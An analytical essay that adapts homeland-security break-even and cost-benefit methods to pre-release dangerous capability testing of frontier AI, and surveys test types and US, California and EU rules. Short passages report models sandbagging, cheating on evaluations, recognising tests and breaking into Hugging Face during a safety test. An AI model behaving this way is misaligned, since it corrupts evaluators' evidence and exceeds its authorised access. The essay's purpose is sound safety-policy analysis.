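# Applying counterterrorism cost-benefit methods to pre-deployment dangerous capability testing

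## What pre-deployment testing is and why its cost is in question

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a pathogen or breaking into computer systems. Developers run these evaluations on their most capable models, which the industry calls frontier models, before releasing them. Governments have started to ask for the tests too, and the European Union now requires them. The tests take money and expert labour, and they delay releases. Economists who study homeland security have a standard method for judging such spending, which is to estimate how much risk a measure removes per dollar. No published study appears to have completed that calculation for AI testing.

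A common worry in biology is that a model could coach an untrained person through work that normally takes a skilled scientist. To test for this, a developer can recruit novices, have them attempt a simulation of the core steps of an attack, and give only some of them the model. If the novices with the model succeed more often, the difference is the model's uplift, meaning how much more people can accomplish with the model than with other tools alone. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, describes this design in *Frontier Capability Assessments* as one of its members' current practices.

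A cyber test can work without human participants. Testers give the model software with a serious unpublished flaw and see whether it finds the flaw and builds a working attack. If the flaw had been published, the model might remember the answer. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build such a test.

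### The main forms of test

The quickest tests are question benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a computer can score. Developers commonly use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which covers knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Another benchmark, LAB-Bench, covers practical biology research. Benchmarks make it easy to compare a model with its predecessor, but a model that can answer questions about laboratory work may still give poor guidance to someone doing it.

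Agent tasks are closer to real work. The model gets a goal and some tools, acts over many steps, and passes if it reaches the goal. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub. The search for an unpublished flaw is also an agent task.

Other tests need people. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, improvising as an attacker would. In a trial with human participants, like the one with novices, testers measure what people achieve with and without the model. Both methods take longer than a benchmark, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, they can probe complicated scenarios more deeply and give evidence that applies better outside the test.

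Developers already combine these forms of testing in a way that economises to some extent. They can begin by comparing the new model with an older one that they judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, they may stop there. If it doesn't, they can look for a bottleneck, a skill that experts think an attacker would need and that the model might supply, such as hands-on laboratory technique. If no bottleneck remains, they can simulate a large part of the attack from end to end. In practice the stages overlap, and a developer may run an expensive human trial early to check that the supposed bottleneck is real.

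A low score at any stage needs careful interpretation because the model may lack the skill, may have refused to answer, or may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

### Who runs the tests, and what a result sets off

Developers do much of this work themselves, and government bodies do some of it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that these agreements left out other frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that by June 2026 OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for White House review, and the administration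 was pressing Meta to join them.

The third group is independent evaluators, among the better known of which are METR, Apollo Research and EquiStamp. They can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies.

The consequences of a test result depend on whether it reaches a capability threshold, a level of tested capability at which a developer or regulator has said in advance that safeguards or other action must follow. Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a released model can do, such as filters on dangerous requests or limits on who has access. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published frameworks built around such thresholds. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds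 create and deploy a biological or chemical weapon. Some frameworks list the safeguards a developer must have in place once a model reaches the threshold. Others call for a second assessment, with the safeguards on, to decide whether release is acceptable.

Capability thresholds are a peculiar way to set a safety standard. Aviation and nuclear regulators set limits on the probability of harm. US aviation authorities limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, and the UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review published in April, observes that a capability threshold describes the model and stands in for a probability that nobody has stated. The threshold mostly leaves out who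 the attackers are and what else stands in their way. The review concludes that this makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate. The same is true of the tests, because a developer who doesn't know how much harm a threshold represents can't know how much to spend on detecting that a model has crossed it.

### The rules at the end of 2026

In the United States, federal testing is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), sets up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The order also sets up a framework under which developers may give the government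 access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The administration completed the framework by its early August deadline, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or a start date. The document was still not public on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't estimate what the federal tests catch.

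The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, and that no outside body is in a position to catch errors. It proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors, but concedes that this would add time and expense.

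The order's testing provisions cover cyber capabilities only. Biological and chemical threats fall under a second voluntary text, the accord that Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it calls for internal controls to monitor what models can do, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, which could be done without any outsider running a new capability test.

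California's SB 53, a binding law that took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025), mostly requires companies to disclose information. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), certain developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available, send catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, presents this as a way to produce evidence, in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws based on transparency and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.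 *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California still sets no standard that a model must meet before release and requires no audit.

The EU goes further. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do damage across the European market, to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also mitigate the risks they find. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among the dangers in scope. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand access to a model for evaluation,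 order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

Neither the executive order nor Article 55 specifies how much testing is enough. The "state of the art" changes over time, and "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum.

### Testers short of time

Testers say they already get less time and access than they need. In July 2026 some told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days where they once had weeks. Harder security tests were using so much computing power that they were becoming prohibitively expensive. Outside researchers often shared a single access point with a usage cap, which they hit before they could run a large evaluation.

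The models were also getting harder to measure. Many scored so high on routine cyber benchmarks that their scores no longer distinguished them. Chan said that models were cheating more and learning to recognise when they were being tested. Testing had also begun to cause harm itself. In the week before the article appeared, OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued that public release is no longer the barrier that matters, because a capable misaligned model would do its damage during training or internal evaluation.

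Testers have an interest in asking for more time and access, and a handful of interviews doesn't show how common shortages of either are. But if their account is even roughly right, developers are already limiting tests, and someone is deciding which ones to drop, with or without a method.

### Putting a price on risk

Economists would start from expected loss, which is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the loss if it happens, summed over the possible events. To add deaths to property damage, they convert deaths to dollars using the value of a statistical life. This value reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own chance of dying this year by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value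 of a statistical life in that group is $10 million, which is not far from the values US agencies have used in recent years.

In an example with invented figures, releasing a model creates a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $10 billion, so the expected loss is $10 million. The release also creates a one-in-ten chance of a computer outage that costs $50 million, which adds $5 million and brings the total expected loss to $15 million. If testing and the safeguards it triggers remove a fifth of this, they avert $3 million of expected loss. If they cost $2 million, the net benefit (expected losses averted minus cost) is $1 million, so they are worth paying for.

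But if the chance of the deadly attack is one in 10,000, the total falls to $6 million, a fifth of it is $1.2 million, and the same programme loses $800,000. Hardly anyone could say confidently which of the two probabilities is right.

This makes it hard to say which of these tests remove enough risk to justify their cost. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the methods that risk managers use to choose between options such as releasing, delaying or restricting a model. One is cost-benefit analysis. Another is robust decision making, which climate planners use to check a plan against many possible futures instead of relying on a single forecast. The reviewers found the suitability of all these methods for frontier AI "largely untested". They note that Meta's framework pairs risk assessments with benefit assessments, and that under its own framework Anthropic weighs risks against benefits when setting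 deployment standards. But these assessments concern whether to release a model, and a developer could do them well without learning whether a particular test was worth running.

The review also makes a stronger claim, citing an international standard on risk assessment techniques. It argues that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty, and that it struggles with unquantifiable harms and effects on the public at large. The invented example supports the point about uncertainty. The claim seems weaker as a reason to abandon the calculation, because a company that cuts a tester's time from weeks to days has still made the trade-off, but without calculating it. Counterterrorism is also a safety-critical field full of uncertain probabilities, and economists there have used cost-benefit analysis anyway.

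## How counterterrorism spending is weighed against risk

The United States greatly increased its spending on domestic security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the civil engineer Mark Stewart ask whether the gain in safety is worth the money. They argue that the usual question, whether the spending has made the country safer, is the wrong one, because even posting one guard at the entrance of one building makes the country microscopically safer. They have applied the same short equation to air marshals, airport body scanners and the whole increase in homeland security spending.

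### The net benefit equation

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, write the equation this way:

net benefit = (attack probability × loss × risk reduction) − cost

The attack probability is the chance of a successful attack, usually over a year, if the measure did not exist. The loss covers deaths (converted to dollars), physical damage and indirect effects such as lost tourism. Risk reduction is how much the measure deters, foils or disrupts an attack, or protects people from it. The cost is that of providing the measure. A measure passes if its net benefit is above zero.

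Multiplying probability by loss treats a 1 percent chance of losing $50 billion as equal to a certain loss of $500 million. Most people would not consider the two equal if the larger loss would ruin them. But governments can absorb losses that would ruin a person, and the White House budget office tells agencies to use expected values. The equation can be extended to allow for risk aversion, but Stewart and Mueller do not do this in their aviation study.

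Of the four inputs, the cost is usually the easiest to find and the attack probability the hardest. So they turn the equation around. Setting the net benefit to zero and solving for the probability gives

break-even attack probability = cost ÷ (loss × risk reduction)

With break-even analysis, the analyst doesn't have to guess how often terrorists will attack. The analyst calculates the attack rate at which the measure would break even, and officials, who may have intelligence that the analyst lacks, compare it with their own view of the threat and decide. If they trust their estimate of the threat but doubt the measure, they can instead solve for the risk reduction it would need to achieve.

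### How layers of security combine

The aviation study concerns a repeat of 9/11, in which a small group seizes an airliner and flies it into a building. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport security, lists 21 layers of protection for air travel. Some, such as checked-baggage screening, would do little against a hijacking. Stewart and Mueller keep 11 that operate before boarding, including intelligence work, the no-fly list and the checkpoint. They add passengers who fight back, the flight crew, any police officers on board, and the hardened cockpit door. Then they ask how much secondary cockpit barriers, armed pilots and air marshals would contribute on top of these.

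Hijackers have to get past every layer, because any one of them can foil the plot. If the layers fail independently of each other, the chance of getting past them all is the product of their failure rates. So

chance of foiling the hijacking = 1 − (product of every layer's failure rate)

Stewart and Mueller assume that each of the 11 layers before boarding catches only 10 percent of hijackers. The chance of getting past all 11 is 0.9¹¹, or about 31 percent, so these layers stop 69 percent. For the layers on board, Stewart and Mueller assume that passengers have a 5 percent chance of foiling the attempt, the crew 10 percent, police officers 1 percent and the cockpit door 75 percent. A hijacker's chance of getting past every layer is 0.31 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.25, or a little under 7 percent. The existing layers therefore foil about 93 percent of attempts.

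All of these rates are judgments, and Stewart and Mueller deliberately chose low ones. Other researchers have put the rate for checkpoint screening alone at about 50 percent, or even 75 to 85 percent. Low rates for the existing layers favour the new measures by leaving more hijackers for them to stop.

A secondary barrier is a light gate that the crew puts across the aisle when the cockpit door opens in flight for a meal or toilet break. Stewart and Mueller assume it would stop three-quarters of the hijackers who got that far, which raises the total by 5 percentage points, from 93 to 98 percent. Armed pilots, who volunteer to carry guns to defend the cockpit, add 1.6 points if they are on a quarter of flights and nearly always succeed. The study rounds this to 2.

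Air marshals add only 0.6 of a point, which the study rounds up to 1. It assumes that a marshal on the plane would almost certainly stop a hijacking, but outside estimates put marshals on fewer than 5 percent of flights. Stewart and Mueller double this to 10 percent to account for marshals choosing riskier flights. Other security layers also foil most plots before a marshal could act.

### What each measure needs to break even

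To estimate the cost of the attack, Stewart and Mueller start with 9/11, which they estimate cost close to $200 billion, including up to $150 billion in damage to the wider economy. Most of the total came from the two planes that hit the World Trade Center, so they take $100 billion as the upper bound for one plane. An attack like the one on the Pentagon might cost $10 billion. They use $50 billion as a reasonable middle figure.

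The cost estimates are more certain. Fitting barriers to about 6,000 aircraft at $30,000 each costs $180 million. Rounded up to $200 million and spread over 20 years at a 3 percent discount rate, the cost is $13.5 million a year. Armed pilots cost the government $22 million a year. The marshals' budget was $950 million, and airlines had to give them seats worth about $250 million, for a total of $1.2 billion.

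The break-even probability for the barriers is $13.5 million divided by 5 percent of $50 billion, or about 0.5 percent a year. The same formula gives the other results.

| Measure | Cost per year | Risk reduction | Break-even rate for a $50 billion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5 points | 0.5% a year (one attack in 200 years) |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2 points | 2% a year (one in 50 years) |
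| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1 point | 240% a year (2.4 attacks every year) |
| Barriers, twice the armed-pilot budget, a quarter of the marshals' funding | $357.5 million | 6 points | 12% a year (one in 8 years) |

The gap between barriers and marshals is so wide that the rough inputs hardly matter. Doubling both the marshals' risk reduction and the loss still leaves a break-even rate of 60 percent a year, or more than one attack every two years. The barriers would break even at an attack probability of 4.5 percent, even with a risk reduction of only 3 points and a loss of only $10 billion. Using the marshals' unrounded risk reduction of 0.6 points would raise their break-even rate to four attacks a year.

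The combined package in the last row looks worse than the barriers alone because it still includes $300 million of marshals. It is better to judge the marshals by what they add once the barriers and extra armed pilots are in place. Restoring their full funding would cost $900 million a year and raise the share of foiled hijackings by 0.1 percentage points, so the extra money would break even at 18 attacks a year. An average over a whole programme can easily hide a component that adds little for its cost, and the same could happen with a suite of AI tests.

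The break-even figure of 2.4 attacks a year includes the 93 percent of attempts that other layers would foil anyway, because the study measures risk reduction in percentage points of all attempts. It does not mean 2.4 hijackings that end in a crash. For illustration, the break-even rate can be recalculated using only the hijackings that would get past every other layer. Marshals stop 10 percent of those, so their rate becomes $1.2 billion ÷ ($50 billion × 0.10), or 24 percent a year, which is roughly one such hijacking every four years. The barriers' rate falls to about 0.04 percent a year.

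The ranking stays the same, and marshals still look like poor value, because even one such hijacking every four years is far more than the record since 2001 suggests. But the threshold seems much less absurd. Anyone who borrows the method has to measure the attack probability and the risk reduction from the same starting point. For a new measure, the natural starting point is the risk that remains with existing measures in place.

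### The audit of $75 billion a year

In their 2011 paper, Mueller and Stewart applied the equation to the growth in American homeland security spending since 2001. They put the increase at $75 billion a year by 2009: $50 billion in federal spending, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion by states and local governments. They left out private spending, delays to passengers, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Including these would have made the spending harder to justify.

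Mueller and Stewart had no layered model for a programme this broad, so they assumed that the measures in place before 9/11, together with the public's new vigilance, remove 50 percent of the risk, and that the added spending removes another 45 percent, for a total of 95. They consider this very generous to the added spending, partly because the cheapest and most effective measures usually come first.

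The table gives their results for attacks of different sizes, as net benefits in billions of dollars a year. A figure of −75 means the country gets almost no benefit from its spending.

| Loss from one attack | Break-even rate | Net benefit at 1% a year | At 5% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year | −75 | −75 | −75 | −75 |
| $5 billion (London bombings, 2005) | 33 a year | −75 | −75 | −74 | −73 |
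| $200 billion (9/11) | 1 a year | −74 | −71 | −53 | +15 |
| $1 trillion (nuclear attack on a port) | 1 in 6 years | −71 | −53 | +38 | +375 |
| $5 trillion (nuclear attack at Grand Central, New York) | 1 in 30 years | −53 | +38 | +488 | +2,175 |

The spending is far more than the risk of ordinary terrorism justifies. To be worth its cost, it would have to prevent more than four attacks a day that would each cause $100 million in damage, which is roughly what the car bomb left in Times Square in 2010 might have caused. Even for attacks on the scale of 9/11, the country would have to face about one a year for the spending to be justified.

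The nuclear rows are different. Someone who puts the chance of a nuclear attack on Manhattan at 1 percent a year will conclude that the spending loses $53 billion annually. At 5 percent, it gains $38 billion. Mueller and Stewart reply that a person who finds these scenarios dangerously likely should spend money specifically on preventing nuclear terrorism, because general protection is a poor way to do it. This seems right. The weakest assumption in those rows is that the whole package of spending removes 45 percent of the nuclear risk, since an airport checkpoint does nothing about a bomb in a shipping container. But it is still unclear what the total is worth to someone who believes both the 5 percent and the 45 percent.

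The audit also assesses each size of attack separately, though the country faces all of them at once and the benefits should be added together. For example, if the annual chance of an attack like 9/11 were 5 percent and the annual chance of each nuclear attack were 1 percent, spending that reduced risk by 45 percent would avert $31.5 billion of expected loss a year, still less than half its cost. More than two-thirds of the averted loss would come from the Grand Central bomb.

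The audit has the same baseline problem as the aviation study. Mueller and Stewart define the attack probability as the chance of a successful attack without the new spending. Half the original risk would remain without that spending, which removes 45 of those 50 points, or 90 percent. Using 90 percent instead of 45 would halve every break-even rate in the table. The conclusion about small attacks would not change, but the Grand Central bomb would justify the spending if it were likely to happen once in 60 years.

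One objection is that attacks may be rare because of the spending. Mueller and Stewart answer it with a standard from risk regulation, under which a hazard starts to become unacceptable when it kills one person in 100,000 each year. Without the security measures, terrorism would reach that level only if the measures were preventing more than 3,000 American deaths a year, which is roughly the toll of 9/11. They argue that the plots exposed since 2001 would have killed far fewer people even if every one had succeeded.

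Insurance premiums offer another way to estimate the probability of an attack. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541. Dividing the premium by the property's value suggests that insurers put the annual chance of an attack on it below one in 30,000. Insurers have a reason to estimate this risk accurately because they lose money when they are wrong. But the US government had agreed to bear part of the losses from a large attack, so the premium probably understates the risk.

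### Probability neglect

Mueller and Stewart searched the Department of Homeland Security's published reports and found almost no sign that it had done such calculations itself. They found one numerical estimate of risk reduction and none of the likelihood of an attack, which officials instead described with words such as "imminent" and "persistent". Their book from the same work, *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), describes a 2008 dispute over railway security rules. One rail company complained that the TSA had considered the consequences of an attack but not its probability. The agency answered that it had not tried to quantify the benefits because "risk is dynamic".

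When a danger stirs strong emotions, people concentrate on how bad the outcome would be and pay little attention to how unlikely it is. Mueller and Stewart call this probability neglect, a term they take from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, and describe five habits that let officials do the same. The most familiar is planning around the worst case, such as treating an imagined nuclear bomb in Manhattan as enough reason to spend on much smaller threats.

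To decide which sites to protect, the department also often scored a site's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack out of 80, scored the likelihood of an attack out of 20, and added the two scores. A site that scored 80 for vulnerability and consequences but had no chance of being attacked would outrank a site that scored 40 and was certain to be attacked. Multiplying the scores would have given the first site a risk of zero.

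Officials also ranked risks without measuring them. New York is more likely than Columbus, Ohio, to be attacked, and also more likely to be hit by a tsunami, but knowing this doesn't show how much either city should spend on counterterrorism or sea walls. The other two habits were exaggerating the importance of targets, by calling a great many sites "critical infrastructure", and exaggerating the abilities of terrorists, most of whom Mueller and Stewart consider amateurs.

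According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), the Federal Emergency Management Agency cut the weight of the threat score from 0.20 to 0.10 in some of its grant programmes. It did this deliberately, so that grants would depend less on guesses about what terrorists would do next. But the council rejected giving threats less weight as a way of handling uncertainty. Capability thresholds for AI models leave out the likelihood of an attack, which risks a similar mistake.

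### Break-even analysis in government

Federal agencies use break-even analysis. White House guidance, quoted in the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), tells them to carry out a "threshold" or break-even analysis when they cannot put a price on important benefits. This means working out how high the benefits would have to be to justify the regulation (Sunstein 2024).

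The Department of Homeland Security defined break-even analysis in its risk dictionary, and the IADC Lexicon's *Break-even Analysis* reproduces the entry. In the entry's example, a policy would have to cut the probability of attack a hundredfold to justify its cost, and officials reject it because they think such a reduction is unlikely. Reviewers at the Mercatus Center, who graded the government's analysis of an aircraft security rule, described its reliance on break-even analysis as "about as good as it can do".

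A fuller example comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. A 2004 law told the department to find a reliable way of checking the identity and citizenship of people entering the country. In response, officials proposed that US citizens returning by land from Canada or Mexico should need a passport or similar document. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, calculated how much the rule would have to achieve. They had an estimate of the overall threat, so they solved for the risk reduction:

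critical risk reduction = annual cost of the rule ÷ expected annual loss from terrorism without it

The version of the rule that officials preferred would cost about $360 million a year. This figure covers the documents, the government's expenses and the value to travellers of trips they would no longer take. To estimate the expected loss, LaTourrette and Willis used a model sold to insurers. It combines dozens of kinds of attack with several thousand possible targets and weights each combination by a probability based on expert judgment. It then adds up all the scenarios, unlike the audit, which used separate columns.

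The model predicted an annual average of 450 deaths and $1.3 billion in property damage and business interruption. If each life is valued at $3 million, with a modest allowance for injuries, the expected loss is $2.7 billion, and the rule would have to reduce it by 13 percent. Valuing each life more highly and counting injuries more fully raises the loss to $5.2 billion and lowers the required reduction to 7 percent. LaTourrette and Willis also halved and doubled the level of risk and tried a method that counts little beyond medical bills and lost work. Across these cases, the required reduction ranged from 3.5 to 35 percent.

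LaTourrette and Willis also ran the calculation for a single scenario, a nuclear detonation. At the model's average loss of $42 billion, and with a slightly higher cost estimate of $425 million a year, the rule would pay for itself by preventing one detonation every 100 years. At the model's highest loss, $625 billion, preventing one every 1,400 years would be enough. These thresholds leave out the probability that a detonation would happen at all, or that a document check would stop it. For a rule this broad, LaTourrette and Willis prefer the calculation over all scenarios. A single scenario is better suited to a measure aimed at one weapon or one kind of target.

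The insurance model leaves out indirect economic losses, government buildings and casualties who were not at work. Including them would raise the expected loss and make the rule easier to justify, but the cost estimate may also miss some of the trade that the rule would discourage. Correcting both would still leave the larger question of whether asking for better documents at the border would remove a tenth of the country's terrorism risk. LaTourrette and Willis don't claim to know. They stress that a break-even analysis shows what a regulation needs to achieve but can't predict whether it will.

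### Lessons from 25 research projects

Estimating what a measure would achieve was also the hard part of a later series of studies. From 2016, a team at a research centre on the economics of terrorism analysed the costs and benefits of 25 research projects funded by the Department of Homeland Security. Thrift and von Winterfeldt (2021), in *Risk-Informed Benefit–Cost Analysis for Homeland Security R&D*, report that the team could produce a rough answer for most projects. The exceptions lacked data or had no clear link to any decision the department made. Costs were usually straightforward to estimate, but risk reduction was "complex and difficult". Products that nobody had used yet were the hardest to assess.

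The analysts estimated the chance of a terrorist attack on ferries in New York Harbor by scaling the worldwide record of such attacks to New York. They used models and expert judgment to estimate the chance that an attempt would succeed. They found the likely death toll easier to estimate than either probability because they could use data on past attacks and passenger numbers.

Their most detailed published example is a new protective suit for wildland firefighters. The suit reduced heat absorption by 10 percent, so Thrift and von Winterfeldt assumed it would reduce injuries and deaths by the same percentage. On that assumption, the project had a net benefit of $13.6 million over five years. They had no data showing that injuries fall in proportion to heat absorption, so they also calculated the smallest reduction in injuries and deaths at which the project would break even, which was 3.4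 percent. When they varied all the uncertain inputs together, 90 percent of the results fell between $6.4 million and $43.7 million.

An AI developer must make a similar inference from a test score to a reduction in harm, but has no injury statistics to start from. The most transferable lesson is to vary the inputs and see which ones change the decision. Thrift and von Winterfeldt say this kept the team from fixating on precise estimates. They also say such studies can count better detection, fewer false alarms and better-informed decisions as benefits. The sample probably makes the method look better than it is, because managers chose many of the projects for being in use or close to it and for having data available.

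### Hidden assumptions, adaptive attackers and dependent layers

Farrow and Shapiro (2009), in *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, criticise the department's break-even analyses for leaving key assumptions implicit. Security rules had largely not been subject to the cost-benefit analysis that is routine for transport and environmental rules, partly because the probabilities and consequences were so hard to estimate. Farrow and Shapiro want security regulation to move towards comparing benefits and costs more explicitly, though they expect the change to be difficult.

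Break-even analysis assumes a loss per attack and a risk reduction, then calculates how often attacks would otherwise have to occur for the spending to be justified. The $75 billion audit assumes that the added spending removed 45 percent of the risk, which gives a break-even rate of about one attack like 9/11 a year. If the spending had removed only 10 percent, the rate would be almost four a year. A reader who sees only the break-even rate can't tell how much it depends on the 45 percent assumption.

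Stewart and Mueller reasonably reply that they publish their assumptions so that others can change them. Their aviation study gives break-even rates for several levels of loss and risk reduction, and air marshals do badly at all of them. Publishing the assumptions works less well for the nuclear rows of the audit, where plausible estimates differ by enough to reverse the result.

At Congress's request, the National Research Council reviewed the department's risk analysis, which treated risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, meaning the chance that someone attacks, times the chance that the attack succeeds, times the damage. The council accepted these as sensible headings for thinking about risk but concluded that the formula was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because the three factors depend on each other. Guarding a building changes the chance that anyone attacks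 it, and if attackers change their plans, the damage can change too.

The National Research Council found that, apart from the natural hazard models, none of the Department of Homeland Security's risk analysis methods were adequate for supporting decisions. It warned that some models gave a false impression of precision. It judged the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be near the state of the art because they drew on extensive data and analysts had checked them against real events. For terrorism, it recommended exploring alternatives to fixed attack probabilities, including game theory, which models how each side responds to the other.

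Mueller and Stewart cite this review at length as evidence that the department's analysis was poor. They say less about the fact that their own equation also multiplies a probability, a loss and an effect on risk. In their 2013 paper, they answer the general objection that such methods can't handle an intelligent enemy. They argue that many terrorists are less intelligent and less adaptable than officials suppose, and that their choice of targets is close to random to a defender trying to anticipate them. Break-even analysis also doesn't need a fixed attack probability as an input, because it solves for that probability.

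That last point answers only half of the objection, because the calculation still treats the risk reduction as a fixed number. That number will be too high if attackers respond to a locked cockpit by choosing a train. However, the council requires less precision than its verdict suggests. It noted that even in mature fields, estimates are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more. The barriers cost about one-ninetieth as much as the marshals and stop more hijackings, so the comparison can still favor them despite errors of that size, though such errors could turn a slightly positive result negative.

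A related weakness of the layered model is that it assumes layers fail independently. Stewart and Mueller concede that this may not hold, and give an example in which one layer helps another. If screening keeps guns off the plane, a marshal has a better chance against the hijackers. Layers can also fail together. An aviation industry study they cite found that a trained team could conceivably rush the cockpit within seconds of the door opening, so passengers, crew and marshals might all be too slow to stop it. Similarly, one trick for disguising a dangerous request might get past several of an AI developer's filters at once.

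In the extreme case where the 11 layers before boarding all miss the same people, they would together catch 10 percent of hijackers instead of 69. About 19 percent of attempts would then get through the existing layers, nearly three times the original figure. Each additional measure would have more attempts to stop, and the marshals' break-even rate would fall from 2.4 attacks a year to about 1.3. But an additional measure can also share a weakness with the existing layers. If every team that beats the cockpit door can also push through the secondary barrier, the barrier adds nothing, whatever its success rate in a separate trial.

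## Why a test needs a different formula from a barrier

Airlines serving the United States had to fit hardened cockpit doors by 2003, at $30,000 to $50,000 each, according to Stewart and Mueller. A locked door holds back a hijacker even if nobody has noticed him. But a dangerous capability evaluation lowers risk only if its result leads someone to act differently, for example by adding safeguards or withholding the model. If a developer learns that its model can help someone make a pathogen and releases it unchanged, the developer has paid for the test and the public is in as much danger as before.

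Airport checkpoints also include a test, since a metal detector finds the gun before an officer stops the passenger. The layered model of aviation security combines both steps into a single success rate, which works well enough because an officer who finds a gun will almost always act. An AI developer has more freedom to continue after a bad result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people may misunderstand an accurate result or let other priorities override it. So a formula for tests has to separate the chance of finding the danger from the chance that anyone acts on the finding. It also has to include the cost of acting on false alarms, which the barrier equation leaves out.

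### The value of a test when the default is release

Suppose a developer will release a model without safeguards unless a test gives it a reason to add them. The calculation needs nine quantities, shown here with invented values:

- q, the probability before the test that the model is dangerous: 5 percent
- H, the added loss, meaning the extra expected loss from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, compared with not releasing it: $10 billion
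- s, the sensitivity, or the probability that the test flags a dangerous model: 0.7
- f, the false alarm rate, or the probability that the test flags a model that is not dangerous: 0.1
- a, the chance that the developer acts on a flag by adding safeguards: 0.8
- m, the share of H that the safeguards remove: 0.8
- K, the cost of the safeguards, including the loss to users whose legitimate requests they block: $0.5 billion
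- C, the cost of the test: $2 million
- D, the cost of the delay: $50 million

The test can turn out in five ways. The table compares each of them with releasing the model untested.

| What happens | Probability | Gain or loss | Probability × gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, flag, safeguards added | q·s·a = 2.8% | m·H − K = +$7.5 billion | +$210 million |
| Dangerous model, flag ignored | q·s·(1 − a) = 0.7% | 0 | 0 |
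| Dangerous model, no flag | q·(1 − s) = 1.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless model, flag, safeguards added | (1 − q)·f·a = 7.6% | −K = −$0.5 billion | −$38 million |
| Harmless model, no flag or flag ignored | 87.4% | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the last column and subtracting the cost of the test and the delay, which the developer pays in every case, gives

net benefit = q·s·a·(m·H − K) − (1 − q)·f·a·K − C − D

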